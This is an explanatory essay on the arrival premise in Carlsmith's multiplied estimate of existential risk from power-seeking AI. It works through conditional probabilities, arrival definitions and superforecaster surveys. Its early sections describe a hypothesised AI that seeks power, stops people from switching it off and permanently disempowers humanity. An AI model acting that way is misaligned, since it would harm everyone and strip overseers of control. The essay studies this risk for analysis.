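# How the premise that powerful AI arrives by a given date affects multiplied estimates of AI risk

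## The six-premise estimate and its first premise

An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of human control over the future could be another. Many writers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence might cause such a catastrophe, and some have estimated the probability. They can't calculate it from past cases, so each estimate is a credence, a measure of how strongly one person believes a claim. A forecaster can make such a credence easier to inspect by splitting the catastrophe into steps, judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities.

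The best-known multiplied estimate of AI risk appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith uses six premises to estimate a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power against human intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first, the arrival premise, is that it will become possible to build a certain kind of powerful AI by 2070. He gave this premise a probability of 65%.

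The reasoning behind the premises starts from the idea that power, such as money, computing capacity or influence, helps an agent pursue almost any goal. A system with badly chosen goals might therefore try to gain power and to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

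### The AI systems that the premises describe

Carlsmith calls the relevant systems APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system must have all three properties to count.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems can qualify if together they more or less fully automate the tasks. He set this bar below "human-level AI", artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and accepted that it would include some systems that pose little threat by themselves. The lower bar makes the arrival premise easier to satisfy.

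Agentic planning means that the system makes plans and carries them out to achieve objectives, guided by a model of the world. An example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also counts as a planner in this sense, but a thermostat does not. A language model that can write an excellent business plan on request qualifies only if it chooses its output as a means to some objective.

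To have strategic awareness, a system must plan with a model that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

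### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith later condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an Oxford University Press essay collection, and philosophers still discuss the argument in its six-premise form. Thorstad gives each premise a short label in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The table lists those labels, the premises in plain words, Carlsmith's 2021 credences, and the running product.

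| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
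| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and with great impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until roughly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the premise about incentives at 80% because planning and strategic awareness seemed useful for many tasks that people want to automate. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do those tasks just as well. He put alignment difficulty at 40% because he expected fully reliable objectives to be very hard to instil, but thought that a system only has to behave acceptably in the circumstances it actually meets. Testing might also expose many of the dangerous circumstances before release.

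He put the fourth credence at 65% because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, tempting but flawed systems are probably available. He weighed this against the likelihood of smaller accidents that would serve as warnings, and the strong reasons companies and governments have to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The fifth credence is lower because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering everyone. He had not thought much about the sixth.

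The product is no more precise than the probabilities multiplied to get it. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate shifted between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one that begins with an accidental deployment. To check whether the number of premises affected the result, he restated the argument with three. He kept arrival as a separate premise at the same 65%, and assigned 35% to the difficulty of alignment and 20% to disempowerment amounting to catastrophe. The result was again about 5%. This is a modest check because, as he admitted, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

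In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith reported that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He later described this as more than doubling his estimate soon after the report came out. The note gives no new credences for the individual premises, so the breakdown in the table dates from 2021.

### What "conditional on (1)" means

The rule that licenses the multiplication is the chain rule of probability. Suppose that an employer interviews half of the people who apply for a job and hires 40% of those it interviews, and that it hires nobody without an interview. An applicant picked at random then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of getting the job. In symbols:

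P(interview and job) = P(interview) × P(job | interview)

The vertical bar means "given" or "conditional on". The 40% applies only to applicants who reach the interview. If an applicant used her overall chance of getting the job, 20%, instead of the 40%, she would get 10%, because she would have counted her doubt about the interview twice.

With six steps, each factor after the first is still the probability of a step given every step before it. The steps do not have to be independent. For example, an interview invitation raises an applicant's chance of getting the job, but the probability of getting the job given an invitation already includes that effect.

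In Carlsmith's list, the second premise ends with "| (1)", the third with "| (1)–(2)", and so on, to show that each is conditional on the ones before it. To judge the second premise, a reader supposes that APS systems have become possible and affordable by 2070 and estimates how likely it is that there would be strong incentives to build them. Someone who thinks such systems very unlikely this century can still answer 80%, because her doubt about arrival belongs only in the first factor. The later factors should also reflect whatever else would probably be true in a world where the systems had arrived, which is hard to imagine. Carlsmith lists this difficulty among the possible biases of long arguments.

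Thorstad states the six premises without the conditions and notes that this departs from Carlsmith. The change doesn't weaken his argument, which disputes the reasons for premises 3 and 4, but it would matter to anyone assigning probabilities to the premises. For example, the unconditional probability of disempowerment by 2070 already accounts for the chance that no APS system is feasible by then, so multiplying it by 65% would count that chance twice.

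### The cutoff year

Carlsmith's list opens with "By 2070", and that date applies to all six premises, so the product is the probability that the whole sequence, including the permanent disempowerment of humanity, is complete by that year. If APS systems first become feasible in 2065, the arrival premise is true, but only five years remain for people to deploy them, for the damage to occur and for humanity to lose control permanently. A credence for premise 4 or 5 must therefore allow for arrival late in the period as well as early. Carlsmith stresses that his figures are specifically for 2070 and that a later date would raise them.

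Carlsmith chose 2070 mainly to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He says his main arguments do not require APS systems to appear within any particular period. Timing matters to them mostly because the further off the systems are, the less we can learn from present-day AI about the risks they would pose. A reader who expects APS systems in 2150 would have to reject the 5% figure but could still accept everything Carlsmith writes about incentives, alignment and the usefulness of power.

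### What the 65% rests on

The first of the six credences is among the least defended in the report. Carlsmith says he focuses on premises 2 to 5, and he discusses the likelihood of arrival in less than a page. In his final list, he explains that the 65% comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss. That forecast drew on recent investigations at Open Philanthropy, expert opinion and his own opinion. He also offers three outside figures, which he calls quick data points.

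One comes from a model that Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, published in 2020. It uses the human brain as an anchor and extrapolates from trends in the scaling of machine learning. The model gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. The term means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Carlsmith also cites Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In mid-April 2021, its forecasters gave a median probability of 54% to human–machine intelligence parity by 2040, and a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. Carlsmith refers readers to the question pages for the definitions of both milestones. Taken at face value, these forecasts suggest a probability above 65% by 2070, since they reach roughly even odds about thirty years earlier.

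The remaining figures, from a 2017 survey of experts, are lower and harder to interpret. The experts gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the researchers phrased the question, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The median for the full automation of labour by the same year was 3% or 10%. The two milestones sound similar, so the gap between the answers suggests that they depended heavily on the wording of the questions. Carlsmith calls the experts' views notably inconsistent and gives the specific numbers little weight.

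The three sources support the 65% figure less strongly than they appear to. Cotra's model is one of the Open Philanthropy investigations that had already shaped Carlsmith's judgement, so its agreement with his figure is hardly an independent check. None of the three is about APS systems specifically, and their milestones differ from his and from one another. They do show that a probability somewhat above one half was an ordinary estimate among people who made such forecasts in 2021, and that a survey respondent could give a much lower one.

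Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower than 65%, though anything under about 10% struck him as "weirdly confident". In his view, the difficulty of long-range forecasting does not justify a very low probability, although some people treat it as a reason to assume that a dramatic development will not happen. By the same logic, it would not justify a figure close to 100% either. Some critics doubt on technical grounds that anyone could build systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2070. Thorstad cites Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book and his own work for these doubts.

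In a comment on his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called the timelines premise "fairly weak", in the logical sense that it assumes little. A catastrophe of the kind he describes could conceivably happen without strong incentives to build APS systems, but it could hardly happen before anyone was able to build them. Nearly every route to the conclusion therefore requires the timelines premise, whatever probability a reader gives it. In the report, Carlsmith invites readers with different forecasts to replace the 65% with their own.

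## How the first probability scales the total

Carlsmith's six premises reduce to two factors: the chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070, and the chance that everything needed for a catastrophe then follows. Let p stand for the arrival probability and c for the risk given arrival, which is the product of the five later credences. Then:

total = p × c

With Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, c is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 7.9%. Multiplying c by the first probability, 65%, gives the total of 5.1%. His three-premise version gives nearly the same c, 7%.

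Dividing a forecaster's total by p, the probability of arrival, gives c. Forecasters with the same total have different values of c if their values of p differ. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the total at 5%. Ana gives arrival a probability of 65%, so her c is about 8%, while Ben gives it only 10%, so his c is 50%. If they both learned that APS systems were now feasible, Ana's total would rise to about 8% and Ben's to 50%.

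### How far the arrival premise can move the total

Changing any one factor by a given proportion changes the product by the same proportion. Halving the arrival probability from 65% to 32.5% halves the total to 2.6%, and so does halving the credence for alignment difficulty from 40% to 20%. A given change in percentage points has a larger effect when the factor is smaller. Adding ten points to the arrival probability raises the total by 0.8 points, while adding ten points to alignment difficulty raises it by 1.3, because ten is a larger share of 40 than of 65.

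The factors also differ in how much further they can rise. No probability can exceed 100%, so raising a factor from its starting value p can multiply the total by at most 1/p. For arrival, which starts at 65%, that limit is 1.54. Carlsmith remarks that his figures would be higher if one took the development of sufficiently advanced systems as given. With his other five credences unchanged, the total would rise from 5.1% to only 7.9%. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment, both at 40%, can rise further. Certainty about either one would multiply the total by 2.5, to 12.8%.

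In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that he thought it overconfident to be about 94% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070. Being certain that powerful AI will arrive by then does little to meet this objection, since it lowers the chance of avoiding the six-premise catastrophe only from 95% to 92%. Someone who finds Carlsmith's conclusion far too reassuring has to dispute the later premises or believe that much of the risk lies outside the argument.

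Arrival matters far more for a reader who starts out doubtful. If that reader gives it a 10% probability, becoming certain of it multiplies the total by ten. The table shows the totals for five arrival probabilities, with c fixed at 7.9%.

| Arrival probability (p) | Total | Ceiling on any further increase from p (1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | × 10 |
| 30% | 2.4% | × 3.3 |
| 65% | 5.1% | × 1.54 |
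| 90% | 7.1% | × 1.11 |
| 100% | 7.9% | × 1 |

If two people put the probability of arrival at 65% and 90% but agree about the rest, their totals differ by only two percentage points. A change from 10% to 65% matters more, because it multiplies the total by 6.5. A low enough probability of arrival can bring the total arbitrarily close to zero.

### Substituting another forecast

The table shows how the total changes when readers replace Carlsmith's 65% with their own probability, as he invites them to do. It assumes that c stays the same when p changes. This may be wrong, for instance because someone who thinks arrival by 2070 is more likely usually also expects it sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.

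A reader who changes only p still accepts Carlsmith's estimates for everything else. If she sets p to 30% and gets 2.4%, the result combines her view of AI progress with his views on incentives, alignment and disempowerment. Carlsmith also lets readers choose a different milestone of AI progress, but they then have to estimate c again as well as p, because his later credences are conditional on APS systems.

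Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then thought about 4% would be more accurate because he had set the probability of premise 4 too low. He attributed the remaining gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, which is a difference in c.

### Why the product is a lower bound

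The product counts only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

He gives several examples. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. They might unintentionally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Systems that do not meet the APS definition might also seek power in unintended ways.

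Curiosity and accidental deployment lead to an APS catastrophe only if someone is able to build APS systems, so the risk from them still rises and falls with p. A catastrophe caused by other systems could happen even if APS systems never became feasible. To include it, a forecaster needs a second branch:

P(catastrophe) = p × (risk with arrival) + (1 − p) × (risk without arrival)

Here "risk with arrival" covers every route to catastrophe once APS systems are feasible, including the routes that c leaves out.

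In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith works through a sum of this kind with invented numbers. He imagines someone who thinks GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". She puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Her total is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Without the second branch, it would be 40%.

The six-premise product leaves out the second branch, the risk if powerful AI doesn't arrive by the given date. At Carlsmith's 65% probability of arrival, this omission may matter little. If the risk without arrival were, for illustration, 1%, the missing branch would add about a third of a percentage point. At an arrival probability of 10%, it would add 0.9 points, more than the 0.8 points from the product. So the less likely a reader thinks arrival is, the less reliable the product is as an estimate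 of the total risk.

Carlsmith called his allowance of one or two percentage points for all such cases "especially unprincipled". In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that premises 4 to 6 would be true in almost any catastrophe of this kind, and that the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty were most likely to be false. He did not think the cases he had in mind made up more than about 50% of the risk. This limit is loose, since a full 50% would double the total to about 10%, while one or two points are 16% to 28% of the enlarged total.

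Even the enlarged total covers only one type of AI risk. Carlsmith excludes catastrophes in which the wrong people gain power through AI, and those in which badly designed systems cause the damage without seeking power.

### What changed in May 2022

Within the six premises, a higher arrival probability alone cannot explain Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10%. With c at 7.9%, a total of 10% would require an arrival probability of 127%.

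The new figure might include scenarios outside the premises, because Carlsmith describes it as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Adding his one or two points for those scenarios to 7.9% gives at most 9.9%, just short of the new figure. If we assume, more generously, that all of those scenarios also depend on APS systems, certain arrival would multiply the extra points by 1.54 too, and the total could reach 11%. But to reach the new figure this way, he would have needed to start from the full two points and raise p above 91%. Starting from one point, certain arrival would give only 9.4%.

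Something other than p therefore probably went up. If p stayed at 65%, c had to rise from 7.9% to more than 15.4% for the product to pass 10%. Raising the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 56% each would have been enough. If p rose to 90%, c still had to exceed 11%. Carlsmith could also have given more weight to scenarios outside the premises, which would have raised the overall figure without changing any of the six credences.

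His later account supports the view that the risk given arrival was the main problem. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he says he realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. Dividing it by his 65% implied a chance of about 92% that humanity would avoid existential catastrophe if the systems were developed. He expected to be "more than 8% scared" when faced with a machine that outdoes humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

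Carlsmith considers whether this reasoning should give weight to a fear he had not yet felt. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate beforehand. He calls this a judgement call, but tends to trust his future self, who will have much more evidence. The essay gives no new probability of arrival (p), so that may have risen too.

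Another example in the essay, which he credits to Katja Grace, helps show how much of a change in a risk estimate the arrival of powerful AI can explain. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign after a mile. If no sign appears, her estimate should rise to 10%, which is the old figure divided by 0.8. She should not raise it in advance, because there is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her estimate will fall to zero. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 8%.

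If she passes the place for the sign and finds that her estimate has jumped to 50%, the missing sign cannot be the whole explanation. Either she has learned something worrying about the size of the waterfall, or her earlier estimate did not reflect what she believed. Similarly, growing certainty about arrival could have multiplied Carlsmith's six-premise total by at most 1.54, but his revision more than doubled his estimate.

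By the rules of probability, a person should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will later double. Carlsmith accepts that this applied to him in 2021, and asks whether he had since received enough worrying evidence to justify the increase in his credence. He says that he may have, or that he may simply have been wrong.

### The range from 1% to 40%

Carlsmith got a range of about 1% to 40% from low and high values for the premises, but he does not list those values. Lowering the arrival probability to about 13% would be enough to bring the total down to 1%. A total of 40% would also require higher probabilities for the later premises, because even if arrival were certain, c would have to be at least 40%, about five times its central value.

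In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he quoted a version of the range that went down to about 0.1%. To reach that figure by lowering only the probability that powerful AI arrives, he would have had to set it at 1.3%, far below the 10% that he already considered too confident. That version presumably also used low values for some of the later premises.

Carlsmith also tried drawing values for the premises at random from distributions. This narrowed the range a little, since random draws rarely make all the values low or all of them high. But he warns that the method misses some correlations. For example, if AI systems turn out to be better at deceiving people than he expects, alignment could be harder and disempowerment more likely. Independent draws would then combine high values for those two premises too rarely, and so understate the chance of a high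 total.

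## How the definition of arrival changes the first probability

A forecast used to replace Carlsmith's 65% may be about a different event. Many forecasts are about AGI, transformative AI or the full automation of labour rather than APS systems, and they differ on what counts as arrival. The type of system and the definition of arrival both change p, the probability of arrival, and the meaning of c, the risk given arrival.

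### Which system, and what counts as arriving

An APS system has to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion. AGI usually means something broader, such as software that can do any job a person can. Transformative AI is any AI that changes the world enough, so a forecaster can identify it only by its effects. Full automation of labour means machines could take over every occupation.

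After choosing a system, a forecaster still has to define what counts as its arrival. Carlsmith's first premise is only that it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, so it could be true even if nobody builds any. Other forecasters ask whether the system will exist, whether its use will transform the economy, or whether people will recognise it for what it is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of the institute's forecasting panel agree that it exists. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could therefore use an equally capable system in secret for years without AGI counting as having arrived. In spring 2026 the experts' median arrival date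 was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who shares that median but has some doubt that AGI will arrive before 2100 would give less than even odds of arrival by 2050.

Adding a requirement to the definition of arrival cannot raise the first probability, p. APS systems can't exist by 2070 unless it is possible to build them by then, so the probability that they exist by that date is no higher than the probability that they are possible to build.

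### One group's forecasts for APS systems and AGI

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked the same group of superforecasters about APS systems and about AGI. The company selects superforecasters for their accurate record on short-range questions. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the project with a $231,000 contract.

In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom had expertise in AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report. Working alone, they gave credences for his six premises, though one did not answer the question on alignment difficulty. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined them. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for final updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

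The 21 reviewers' median for the arrival premise was 67.5%, close to Carlsmith's 65%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with seven below 50% and seven at 85% or more. By May 2023 the group's median had risen to 80%. The definition was the same in both rounds, so the increase must have come from the discussion, the new members or events between the rounds, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

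One reviewer thought that "strategic awareness" could mean two different things and answered every question twice. The public spreadsheet gives only the average of each pair of answers, which is 91.5% for arrival. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the lower answer must have been at least 83%. The ambiguity therefore made little difference to this reviewer's p, although it might have mattered more for other reviewers.

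The group also forecast whether AGI would exist, defined as software that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The final medians were 12% by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 2070 figure is half the probability the group gave APS systems for that year.

Several differences between the questions could explain this. An APS system has to excel only at certain tasks, while AGI has to manage every job. A system that cost a government $10,000 an hour might be financially feasible, but it would fail the $25 test for AGI. AGI also has to exist, while APS systems only have to be possible. The medians do not show how much each difference contributed, and the spreadsheet has no individual answers for AGI that might help separate their effects.

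If AGI in this sense implies that APS systems are feasible, the medians give a probability of about 40% that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but AGI will not yet exist. The implication is plausible but not certain, because a large collection of specialised programs might do every job without any of them planning or understanding power in the way Carlsmith's definition requires.

### A second panel of superforecasters

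A different group gave AGI a much lower probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various threats to humanity over four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in a follow-up "postmortem" survey, the median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among the 78 superforecasters who answered and 25% among the 59 experts.

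The definition of AGI cannot explain most of the gap between 13% and Good Judgment's 40%. The survey defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI causes a comparably profound transformation. This is close to the $25 definition, and arguably easier to satisfy because it offers a second way to qualify. The procedures differed more than the definitions. Good Judgment's forecasters discussed their answers and could update them until May 2023, while the tournament's participants answered the survey individually between November 2022 and February 2023, with no reward for accuracy. The two groups also consisted of different people, so anyone who adopts "the superforecasters' view" of AGI has to choose a group as well as a definition.

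In the survey, the superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070. To count as transformative, AI had to lead to a year in which the world's real GDP was more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. The table compares the survey answers with two forecasts from the tournament itself.

| Milestone | What counts as arrival | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
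| A single system that passes four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Someone has trained and tested it, and the public knows of it | Even odds by 2060 |
| AGI | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| AGI as a cheap substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation | The scenario occurs | 13% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI | World GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 |

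Some of these differences make sense. AI could pass a set of tests long before it could replace all workers, and it could replace many workers without making the world economy grow by 15% in a year. The Bostrom forecast is harder to explain. A straight line between its values for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070, more than three times the 13% for AGI. AGI should exist before a philosopher confirms it, so the higher figure makes sense only if the forecasters thought Bostrom would accept a less capable system.

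The superforecasters may have been inconsistent. In the postmortem, about 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next fifty years, which meant by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain that difference. They also gave the jump in GDP a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although a jump by 2070 would also count as a jump by 2100. Hadshar notes that participants gave longer timelines when asked about AGI directly than when the forecasts came from less direct questions.

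An even larger gap appears in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. When a model from the research organisation Epoch used the superforecasters' views for some of its inputs, it gave transformative AI a 53% chance by 2070. The gap arises partly because the two forecasts define transformative AI differently. Epoch's model estimates when AI will match human performance on a transformative task, while the survey question is about when AI's effect will show up in GDP. The model's other assumptions are also Epoch's, not the superforecasters'. Someone looking for a value of p for "transformative AI" could therefore find either 53% or 3.8%, and either could be said to represent the same superforecasters' views.

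### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The 2017 expert survey that Carlsmith cites has a similar gap between its forecasts for machines doing every task and for the full automation of labour. The research group AI Impacts has continued the series with nearly identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so later results can show whether the gap has lasted.

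The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations remains, though it has narrowed. The table gives the year by which the aggregate forecast reached 50%. The task dates and the latest survey's occupation date come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The earlier occupation dates come from a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

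| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. One possible explanation is that full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the milestone as a matter of economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey question was when occupations would become "fully automatable", a phrase that also appears in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and an occupation can be automatable while people still do it. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, because it is easier to picture a hospital without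 nurses than to judge whether one would be feasible.

According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 survey do not know why the gap is so large, but they suggest that different definitions and ways of asking the question may explain part of it. The gap was only ten years at a lower probability, with the 2023 forecasts reaching 10% in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every occupation. The two sets of forecasts therefore differed mainly in how long the last and hardest jobs would take to automate.

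For an estimate with a 2070 cutoff, the choice of question determines whether p is above or below one half. In the answers from December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the probability reaches 50% in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. The researchers think staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. A more representative sample might have changed both dates, but it would not obviously have closed the gap between them.

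Readers are much more likely to come across the earlier dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the task forecasts have received far more coverage than the occupation forecasts, and it combines the two into a single estimate. That estimate is a useful summary of expert opinion but an awkward first premise, because c needs to be conditional on a definite event.

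### When a stricter definition leaves the total unchanged

A lower p does not by itself mean a lower risk. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. To match Good Judgment's medians, suppose APS systems are feasible by 2070 in 800 of them, and AGI also exists in 400 of those 800. Suppose also that ten futures end in catastrophe by 2070, and that AGI exists in all ten.

A forecaster who defines arrival as APS feasibility finds ten catastrophes among 800 futures, so her c is 1.25%. One who defines it as the existence of AGI finds the same ten among 400, so his c is 2.5%. Their totals are equal:

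80% × 1.25% = 40% × 2.5% = 1%

In general, if every route to catastrophe runs through the stronger system, and the stronger system cannot arrive without the weaker one, then:

P(weaker) × P(catastrophe | weaker) = P(stronger) × P(catastrophe | stronger)

If a stricter definition of arrival halves p, the probability that powerful AI arrives by the given date, it also doubles c, the probability of catastrophe given arrival, because it excludes only futures in which no catastrophe happens. The product of p and c, which is the probability of catastrophe, stays the same.

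Changing the definition of arrival in only one factor gives the wrong total. Multiplying the 40% for AGI by the 1.25% for APS systems gives 0.5%, half the correct total. Multiplying the 80% for APS systems by the 2.5% for AGI gives 2%, twice the correct total. A reader who replaces Carlsmith's 65% with a published AGI forecast and keeps his other five credences makes the first mistake, unless she also thinks they are too high for APS systems.

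If some catastrophes can happen without the stronger system, a stricter definition lowers the product as well as the first probability. Suppose two of the ten catastrophes happen in futures that have APS systems but no AGI. The calculation for AGI then includes only eight catastrophes in 1,000 futures and gives 0.8%. The total risk is still 1%, so a forecaster would have to add the missing 0.2 percentage points separately.

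The same reasoning applies to the definition of arrival. Suppose Carlsmith had counted APS systems as having arrived only if there were also strong incentives to build them. His first two premises would merge into one with a probability of 52%, and c would rise from 7.9% to 9.9%. The total would still be 5.1%, because the uncertainty about incentives would have moved from the second premise to the first.

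### Comparing Good Judgment's two estimates

Good Judgment also asked a question that allows a rough test of this rule: if AGI exists by 2070, how likely is it that humanity will go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI? The median answer was 6%. Multiplying that by the 40% probability of AGI gives 2.4%, while the same group's median total for Carlsmith's chain was 1%.

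Carlsmith's chain has to be complete by 2070, while the AGI question allows another 130 years, so the totals need not match even if every catastrophe required AGI. The extra time matters even more because the group mostly expected AGI to arrive late. Of the 40 percentage points it gave to AGI by 2070, 28 were for the period after the start of 2043.

A forecaster could hold both views without contradiction. If all of the 1% risk by 2070 depends on AGI, then the risk by 2070 given AGI is 2.5%. The 6% answer covers a longer period, so it should exceed 2.5%, and the other 3.5 points are for catastrophes between 2070 and 2200.

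The estimates could have contradicted each other only if the AGI calculation had given the lower figure. If the group had answered 2% instead of 6%, that calculation would have given 0.8% by 2200, less than the 1% for the much shorter period to 2070. At least 0.2 percentage points of the risk would then have had to come from futures without AGI, so it would have been inconsistent to insist that AGI was necessary.

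The comparison is inexact for other reasons too. The AGI question includes catastrophes that don't satisfy all six of Carlsmith's premises. It also excludes catastrophes that follow an arrival after 2070, though the group put another 20 percentage points on AGI arriving between then and 2100. Multiplying medians can also be misleading. The product of the group's six final medians is 0.2%, a fifth of its 1% median estimate for the same chain as a whole. Since a gap that large can appear within one set of questions, the difference between 1% and 2.4% across two sets doesn't establish much.

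### A threshold that is necessary for danger

Carlsmith wanted a capability threshold for systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously as a route to human disempowerment. He chose one that is closer to "necessary" for danger than to "sufficient". AI below it is unlikely to disempower everyone, but AI that reaches it may still be fairly harmless. He had never heard a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and he doubted that one exists.

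This choice raises p and lowers c. The 65% includes futures in which the best APS systems are only slightly better than people at a few important tasks, and such systems would probably not take over the world. Including these futures lowers the average risk after arrival. Carlsmith asks readers to keep this in mind when they assign their overall probabilities.

A low threshold leaves fewer catastrophes outside the calculation, but readers may forget how low it is. Someone who hears "the systems have arrived" may imagine a superintelligence and judge the later premises on that basis. If she then multiplies by a p that also covers much weaker systems, her total will be too high. With Good Judgment's figures, multiplying the 80% for APS systems by the 6% for AGI would give 4.8%, twice the 2.4% that follows from the group's own AGI forecast.

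Carlsmith preferred a more precise threshold: machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is almost the "every task" milestone from the surveys. He did not require it, because he thought weaker systems could already pose the threat.

He rejected transformative AI as a threshold for a different reason. AI that disempowered all humans would have transformed the world, so the transformation is part of the outcome he was trying to forecast. Every catastrophe of this kind would therefore involve transformative AI, and the consistency rule holds. But a forecaster would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is before setting p.

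The GDP test avoids that circularity, but it may miss some catastrophes. Carlsmith points out that disempowerment does not require the economy to grow at any particular rate, and humans might lose control before growth accelerates. Someone who accepts both his 5.1% total and the tournament superforecasters' 3.8% for the jump in GDP by 2070 must believe that at least 1.3 points of the risk come from futures in which the jump never happens. If every catastrophe had to follow the jump, c would have to be about 135%, which is impossible.

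## What the later premises take from the condition of arrival

Whichever definition of arrival a forecaster adopts, Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems become feasible by 2070, would be true whether that happened in 2028 or in 2069. But a reader who supposes the premise is true may give very different estimates for those two dates of how likely people are to align these systems or lose control of them.

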